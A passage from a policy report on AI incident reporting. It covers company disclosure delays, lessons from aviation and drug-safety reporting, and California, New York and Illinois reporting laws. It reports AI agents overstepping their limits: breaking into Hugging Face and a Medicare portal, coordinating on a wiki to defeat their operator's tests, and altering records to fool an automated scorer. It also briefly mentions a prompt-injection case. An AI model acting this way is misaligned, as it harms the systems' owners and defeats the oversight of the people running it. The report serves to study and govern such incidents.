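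Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that company lawyers had pressured them.

OpenAI explained that it regarded the wiki as an instance of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and that it had already disclosed similar instances. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events.

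The choice of category matters because findings about misalignment normally come out on a research timetable. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card (a document on a model's behaviour and safety) with each new model and a risk report every three to six months. A wait of a few months is normal for a study of how models behave, but much too long for a site owner who needs to know that somebody else's agents have taken over the site.

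OpenAI had some grounds for its view. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web notes that an event of this kind has no obvious reporting deadline. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, disagrees with OpenAI but also told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not cover such events.

But the agents were using somebody else's property, so the wiki was not purely a research finding. It looks like a control incident under the definition in the federal guidance, since the agents coordinated without instructions in order to defeat the tests their operator had set. OpenAI could not have applied that guidance at the time, because it appeared only in October. The edits came before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had detected and reported them promptly, officials would have known by early July that its agents could organise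 themselves on an outside website.

Classification also caused trouble in the Medicare case, though less visibly. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address the agency keeps for tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found the flaw and used it to read files, but the agency handled the email as a vulnerability report. Staff first saw it in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and then spent several days checking that the flaw was real. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

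### Reasons for delay and the complaints

Companies most often defend a delay by saying they wanted to finish investigating. OpenAI gave this reason in the Medicare case but has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Fischer and Presta report. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for its own response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company conceded that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

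There is a good case for investigating an incident before telling the public, because early accounts are likely to contain mistakes. OpenAI's first statements on Hugging Face, for example, needed several corrections. The case for waiting to tell the victim is much weaker. On 15 September, Services Australia confirmed that the flaw existed, 88 days after the agent had used it and at least 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach. A two-line warning in August would have let the agency start repairs, even if OpenAI did not yet know what its model had read.

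Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public while in New York for the UN General Assembly. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information. He criticised OpenAI's response at the time, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). After OpenAI apologised, he said the company had been constructive and open with the government since the disclosure, Xinhua reported in *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

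The government had its own reasons to control when the breach was disclosed. The tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready. The breach was disclosed 97 days after it happened and 14 days after OpenAI sent its email.

Google told the public later than some of its peers. Anthropic published its first report on incidents in cybersecurity tests on 30 July, around the time Irregular says it notified the labs. Google confirmed the Gemini incidents 50 days later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with its partner on changes to the tests. If Google contacted those companies promptly, the delay affected the public and other users of such tests rather than the companies, which had the most to lose.

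Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), was fuller but did not name the organisations involved, because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked not to be named. Anthropic had notified each government agency and briefed the White House. It described the real-world impact as minimal and rated the behaviour as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

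According to Hoefer, Philadelphia police still complained that detecting and reporting the tip took roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the complaint is mainly about monitoring. The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, but Anthropic could not have known that before detecting it.

Companies also have reason to delay because, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against them. They are less likely to mention this reason. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

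### Two dozen incidents or tens of thousands of episodes

By mid-September, Reuters had counted about two dozen incidents at OpenAI, while Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes. These figures are not directly comparable because Axios' covers two companies and includes episodes that a search has turned up but people may later dismiss as harmless. The incidents in a count like Reuters' have already been through that sorting.

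As with the visa applications, the total also depends on how events are grouped. The German wiki could count as one incident, or each of its more than 15,000 edits could count separately.

Neither figure is a rate, which would require knowing how many chances the agents had to cause an incident. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, while Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet. Dividing four by 481 million would not give the rate per transcript, because four is the number of models, and Opus 4.7 alone was responsible for four runs. Many of the transcripts also presumably came from agents with no route to the internet, and including them would make the rate look lower than it is for agents that had one. A company that searches more thoroughly will also find more incidents, which would make it look worse than a company that barely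 searches.

Sorting the cases in the table by when the public learned of them can also mislead readers. They cluster in September and October, which makes it look as if agents suddenly became worse, but most of them happened between May and August.

OpenAI's own published reports give a third, smaller count. In mid-September it described six incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The four from October bring the total to ten. Ten well-described incidents are probably more useful to other developers than a total of tens of thousands, but OpenAI chose which ones to describe.

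### Australia's proposed duty to report

Australia has proposed requiring AI companies to report incidents of this kind. The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. It has also set up a taskforce on the Medicare breach, and its agencies have carried out a rapid review. OpenAI has offered to help work out how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI systems.

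The Medicare dates can be used to test whatever text the government produces. A 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have required a report by 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The law would also need to name a recipient, since a prompt report to a public inbox could still have taken days to reach anyone able to act on it. And it would have to cover unreleased models, because the agent that entered the portal ran on an internal model without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products.

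## What incident reporting has revealed in aviation, medicine and other industries

Airlines, hospitals and drug makers have reported incidents for decades, so governments drafting AI reporting laws can learn from their systems. Wei and Heim reviewed nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They use seven dimensions to describe how a reporting system is designed, and the table shows these for three examples.

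| Dimension | Aviation Safety Reporting System | US reports of drug side effects | State data-breach laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots, controllers and other staff, to NASA | Patients, clinicians and manufacturers, to the drug regulator | Companies, to state attorneys general |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Security |
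| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses | Harm | Harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory for manufacturers, voluntary for others | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Confidential | The authority knows the company |
| What follows a report | Alerts and shared lessons | Published data, possible regulatory action | Possible legal action |

Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, so their review is more useful for designing an incident reporting system than for deciding whether AI needs one.

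### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

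The FAA, which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised to waive punishment for most people who reported. According to the NASA paper *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, many in aviation were still uneasy about giving sensitive information to the agency that could discipline them. NASA, which has no regulatory power over airlines, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has since received more than 2.3 million.

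Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA returns the identifying strip to the reporter as a receipt and later destroys the original report. Less than 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. When a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it. After one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather.

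The terms of the immunity are narrower than its reputation suggests. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency won't use a report to punish anyone, but it can still act on a violation it learns about some other way. It will then waive the fine or suspension, though not the finding of a violation, if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show the person to be unqualified;
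- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates but does not regulate.

NASA says the reports contributed to several reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical points in a flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

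Reports are no use if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. NTSB investigators then found 15,214 times since October 2021 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the same airport. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. According to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB also faulted the FAA for not acting on recommendations from local controllers.

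This case is unusual because the total number of operations is known, so incident rates can be calculated. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the airport handled 944,179 commercial operations over the period. There were therefore about 16 close encounters per 1,000 operations, and about nine of the most serious encounters per 100,000.

### Medicine

Medical regulators can rarely calculate from incident reports how often harm occurs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that nobody can use the reports in its database to estimate how often a drug causes a side effect. The FDA does not verify the reports, and its guidance for an earlier database says that many of the reports in that database are duplicates or incomplete. Patients who take a drug without trouble also have no reason to file a report.

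Researchers can measure under-reporting by comparing the reports with a more thorough search for the same events. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review article, cites a finding that as many as 94% of drug reactions went unreported. At that rate, there would be about 17 reactions for every report. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites an older estimate that doctors and patients report 5–10% of reactions, so 1,000 reports would correspond to between 10,000 and 20,000 reactions.

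Severe cases are not reliably reported at higher rates. Only 4% of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme, but staff at one Australian hospital reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary this much, no single multiplier can convert the number of reports into the true number of cases.

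Hospitals also miss harm to patients. The US health department's inspector general reviewed 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients and found that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of them, down from the 86% it reported in 2012, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Staff either did not consider the missed events harmful or did not have to disclose them.

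Organizations don't always file the reports they are required to file. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these, and they reported five. The sample of 15 is small, but if hospitals capture about half of reportable events and report a third of those, outside authorities hear of roughly one in six.

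### Why a rise in reports is hard to interpret

Suppose an AI company files 20 incident reports one year and 40 the next. This table uses invented numbers to show different versions of the second year, all of which produce 40 reports.

| | Incidents | Share detected | Share of detected incidents reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| Second year: more incidents | 200 | 50% | 40% | 40 |
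| Second year: better detection | 100 | 100% | 40% | 40 |
| Second year: more willingness to report | 100 | 50% | 80% | 40 |
| Second year: fewer incidents, better detection and more willingness | 50 | 100% | 80% | 40 |

In the last row, the company has halved its incidents and doubled its reports, so a regulator that punished it for filing more reports would do so despite its improvement.

The comparison also depends on how often the agents ran. If the company ran them a million times in the first year and four million times in the second, even 200 incidents in the second year would mean the rate fell from 100 per million runs to 50.

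Changes in the number of reports are hard to interpret. Reports to NASA fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, most likely because the pandemic grounded many flights. ACSF, an American charter-flight safety group, described a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). It suggested seasonal effects and better safety as reasons, but could not rule out that members had reported less. In the EU, reports of adverse drug reactions rose after a change in the law, mainly because consumers reported more non-serious reactions. Media attention and the novelty of a drug can also raise the numbers, and *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* concludes that researchers cannot separate these effects.

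Using the inspector general's method, reviewers can search a random sample of patient records to estimate how many events a hospital missed. An outside auditor could similarly search a random sample of an AI company's transcripts to estimate how many incidents it missed, if the company had kept the transcripts and the auditor could recognise an incident.

Public databases of AI incidents cannot support this kind of check. The OECD's AI Incident Monitor searches the news for incidents and classifies them, while AIAAIC, AVID and the AI Incident Database rely on public submissions. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) argue that media reports probably capture only a small fraction of incidents, which makes such collections better suited to public accountability than to government analysis. A jump in the number of recorded incidents may just mean that journalists have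 become more interested in AI.

### The main design choices

The best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that make companies tell state attorneys general about data breaches. Under these laws, consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. These results are more persuasive than a count of reports because the complaints came from consumers, not from the companies required to report. But mandates can also accumulate, and 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 cyber reporting requirements by 2023, including some duplicates.

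Voluntary reporting can cover events that no law defines, but only if people take part. When the US railway regulator copied the aviation system, again with NASA receiving the reports, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. For AI, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that reports be mandatory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for the rest. The evidence seems to favour this mixture. The definition of severe events needs careful drafting, though, because California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below their state's threshold for a mandatory report.

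Keeping incident reports secret protects the people who file them, but publishing them lets customers protect themselves and outsiders check the company. Aviation gets some of both benefits by publishing reports without names. But anonymity makes it harder to ask follow-up questions, and NASA's analysts can telephone a reporter only until they return the strip that identifies that person.

The FAA's experience in 1975 is a strong argument for sending voluntary reports to a body that cannot punish. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make them look bad. Croxton and colleagues suggested NIST for this role, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. However, a neutral body has to persuade others to fix the problems it finds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a separate agency to investigate significant AI incidents, much as the NTSB investigates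 transport accidents.

Near misses offer far more material to learn from than harmful events do. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. This volume is also the main argument against collecting them all, because 10 harmful events a year could mean reviewing 3,000 near misses.

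The dispute over safe harbours is about how far to protect companies from legal liability when they report incidents. Supporters, including Kolt and colleagues, argue that companies will say little if reporting exposes them to lawsuits. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports, though this measures intentions rather than behaviour. Fear of litigation can also lead companies to keep fewer records. But a broad safe harbour could deprive victims of evidence and let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting its mistakes. In November 2026 the White House's AI task force urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

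The aviation rules suggest a workable compromise of protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. A similar rule with a 10-day limit would probably not have covered OpenAI's late report of the Medicare breach. Starting the deadline when companies "should have known" about incidents would also give them a reason to look for them, which a deadline that starts at detection does not.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

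GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. The older systems support some of them much better than others.

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses. TWA 514 shows why somebody should collect them. But near-miss systems elsewhere are usually voluntary, and Wei and Heim found a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own. A mandatory version would need a narrow definition and no penalty for the event itself.

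2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. There is no close parallel in the older systems, but the encryption loophole is a warning about exemptions. The Hugging Face attack and the visa applications both began in tests, so a law limited to released products could have missed them.

3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. This has the strongest support. The NTSB's year-long investigation of the Potomac collision produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and it blamed a government regulator. A year is a long time in AI, but the board also published a preliminary report within six weeks.

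4. Require more reliable attribution of agents' actions. Aviation and medicine are little help here, because an aircraft or a medicine is usually easy to identify. The case for this rests on July's events, when Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it.

5. Specify what data developers must preserve. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. AI investigators need the equivalent of that recorder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which prompt injection through an email made Microsoft's Copilot agent reveal sensitive information. Without the email, an investigator could easily mistake such an attack for a control incident. A legal duty to keep records would also counter the temptation to keep fewer.

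6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. Aviation supports the idea and rail is a reason for caution, so a pilot seems right. It should measure whether companies report things they would otherwise have kept quiet, since the number of reports alone would reveal little.

7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry. Both crashes support this. Before TWA 514 the lesson stayed inside one airline, and before the Potomac collision the regulator had the data and did not act on it.

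### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Removing names from incident reports protects pilots because there are so many of them. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so anyone in the industry could probably identify the company behind a detailed report about a swarm of 1,200 agents. Aviation's immunity also mainly protects individuals who fear losing their licences, whereas most AI proposals would protect companies. A confidential channel for AI companies' employees would be closer to the aviation model, although unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes and AI companies have virtually no unions.

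There are many more developers outside the frontier. Matias and Zhang point out that people had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. They also note that University of Toronto researchers showed in June that publicly available models could power a self-spreading computer worm. A scheme built around a few large companies would receive no reports from most of the people running such tools. Pesticide reporting may be a better model for this part of the problem, since it draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government agencies.

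AI also has no standard unit of exposure. Airlines can count flights and hospitals can count patients, but an agent's "run" might be a ten-second answer or several days of work with internet access. Hours of agent activity would be a better measure, especially if companies separated agents with outside access from those without. Even then, a new model might behave so differently from the last that combining their hours would hide the change.

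Finally, the details that make an AI report useful may also make it dangerous or commercially sensitive. A pilot's account of a confusing runway sign helps other pilots and reveals little that is sensitive. An account of how an AI agent got past a company's defences could help an attacker do the same, and an explanation of why it tried might reveal how the developer trained it. NASA can publish a report once it has removed the names. Whoever receives AI reports would often have to remove part of the method as well, and other developers may need that part to check their own systems.

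## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws that make some AI incident reports compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

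### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws. The law puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A model counts even if it is not on sale, so the law would cover OpenAI's internal research model if its training passed the threshold.

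Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES is short:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies;
- a brief, plain description;
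- whether it involved internal use of a model.

The company can amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports, though Cal OES has to review only those from developers.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

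Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it. They must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This requirement comes closer than any other in SB 53 to the situation at OpenAI before the attack, because it does not depend on anyone getting hurt. But the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments without such a minimum gives companies a reason to assess less. The summaries may also be harder to share with other authorities, because the provision on sharing covers incident and whistleblower reports but does not mention the summaries.

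A large developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek the fine. For the smallest company in that group, that maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the section on fines does not apply to them.

### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face attack

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is defined using the term "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

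| Reportable incident | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | No. The agents did carry out a cyberattack and evade control, but the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
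| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The injury requirement produces odd results. The law sets no minimum severity, so an incident in which a model escaped control and bruised a technician with a robot arm could be reportable. A break-in at another company by seven hundred agents is not reportable if it injures no one, unless it also meets the test for deception.

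Arnold and Llerena applied that test in July and thought it unlikely that the attack clearly met every part. At the time, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The altered records that investigators found in August strengthened the case for deception. But the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated scoring system, which is not obviously part of a company's "controls or monitoring", so OpenAI could still argue that the attack did not meet the test.

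The exception for evaluations is also open to interpretation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, pointing out that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. It would clearly apply if a company gave a model a reason to lie about its work and watched whether it did. The exception also applies only to the deception category, so it would not excuse a hacking test in which someone was injured.

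Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest to meet. Most improvements in a model's capabilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and this attack was far from causing mass casualties. One could reasonably argue that the requirement was met, since the law lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe. But the company makes the first decision about whether to report, and a company that preferred not to report could defend that choice. It might also need a long investigation to find out whether the conditions are met, even though reports are meant to get information to the government early.

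A duty to report the attack would have made little difference to timing. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed the attack publicly. But if the message board that staff identified on 27 June had been reportable as an early warning sign, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began.

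### The response in California

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he may not have known about the altered records. A Cal OES spokesperson later added that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible for ordinary cases, such as an outsider stealing customer data from an AI company, but it is less convincing here because the developer's own models carried out the attack.

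Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the attack, which gives the state another way to get information.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that more work was needed. By September he was more critical of the compromise behind it, telling Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI focused more on the earlier bill's mandatory audits, which he thought could have led companies to do more to prevent such incidents. Wiener also joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling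 for an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU reported in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

Legislators set the high bar in SB 53 as a concession. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reported in September 2025 that they had weakened a duty to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A California State Assembly committee analysis attributes other changes, including the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030, to the need to address opposition.

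Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so Newsom's office was only partly right about incident reporting when it answered the criticism by saying that the law was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

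Changing it will therefore probably take a new law. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, now supports strengthening SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk, according to her *ASSURE Act* summary (2026). The bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let Cal OES issue emergency orders.

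Such short deadlines would make first reports less accurate. This is tolerable if officials treat the first version as provisional, since SB 53 already allows amended reports. For incidents that don't need an emergency response, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem. They would also base the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An unexpected result or a failed security measure could then qualify without proof of deception.

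### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena say that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, while Fischer and Presta call the definitions essentially the same. The three laws differ mainly in other provisions.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
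| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Optional | Optional | Mandatory for large developers |
| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

San Francisco Public Press noted that New York's bill, as it stood in September 2025, required reports even when an event had only the potential for serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed changes with the legislature to align the bill with California's law, which has a narrower reporting duty. She signed them on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the Hugging Face attack. An event like the attack would therefore raise the same doubts in New York as in California.

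New York has more room to adjust its system without a new law. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could presumably use this power to ask for more detail in each report. It is less clear whether the department could require reports of events outside the legislature's definition.

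The department's new AI office will oversee incident reporting. It made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The same article quotes the governor's suggestion that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The office has opened a register that large frontier developers must join by 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 has no such register. A list of covered companies would at least let officials identify those that have reported nothing and ask them why.

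The 72-hour deadline may also be less strict than it sounds, because it runs from when a company determines that an incident has occurred, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A company that spent three weeks deciding whether an event qualified would have until day 24 to report it. California's report would be due on day 15 if Cal OES counted from the day the company first found the event. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

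Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits could make incident reporting more reliable if auditors check the events that a company decided not to report. An audit of only the company's written policies would probably miss those events.

### The first year of SB 53

California does not have to publish any figures on incident reports until 2027. From 1 January that year, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the anonymised, combined reports for the legislature and governor. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which links to the reporting portal, gives no count of reports.

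The first total of reported incidents could well be zero. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout had clearly qualified, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or the German wiki. A zero would mainly confirm that the definition excludes the incidents people were worried about. A total of one or two would be hard to interpret without knowing what happened.

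The law has had a clearer effect on other states. A Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It recommends that California:

- build up its capacity to evaluate and assess AI systems;
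- make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

The report also says that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident information will influence California's approach for years. One of its writers now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These close ties to the organisations involved give the contributors useful experience, but are also relevant when weighing the report's advice on how strictly to check companies.

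The Hugging Face attack supports the recommendation on incident information because outsiders saw OpenAI's records only by invitation. So far, the arrangement has relied much more on trust than on verification.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, also supports the basic approach. It compares the three laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The same reasoning counts against the narrow definition of an incident, since legislators had to guess in 2025 what a serious AI failure would look like, and the failures of 2026 were mostly different.

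### Whether the state laws duplicate one another

Critics of state regulation worry that companies operating nationally will face different rules in each state. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, New York's amendments partly addressed this concern by narrowing the differences with California's law. But as the laws become more alike, they also duplicate more of each other's requirements. From January, a single incident could require three reports, with a shorter deadline in New York and Illinois than in California.

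Reporting an incident to more than one state should add only modest work, because California's form has four items and a company could probably reuse most of its answers. A bigger problem may be that officials in the three states could interpret the deception test differently, so a company might have to report to Illinois an event that California regarded as exempt. Companies also have to prepare for Illinois's audits, which take far more work than filling out a short form.

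Under SB 53, Cal OES can let companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of California's, but not another state's rule. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the state laws as tests for a future national framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing company practice became law. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI wants the states' shared rules to become a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

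Until there is a national rule, states could reduce duplication by sharing the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would also make it less likely that a report stays within one state agency and never reaches anyone with the expertise to act on it, which is a more serious problem than paperwork. Arnold and Llerena note that the federal government will often be the main actor when an incident threatens national security. They criticise some state laws for restricting what agencies can share about companies' internal use of AI.

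### Reporting below the compute threshold

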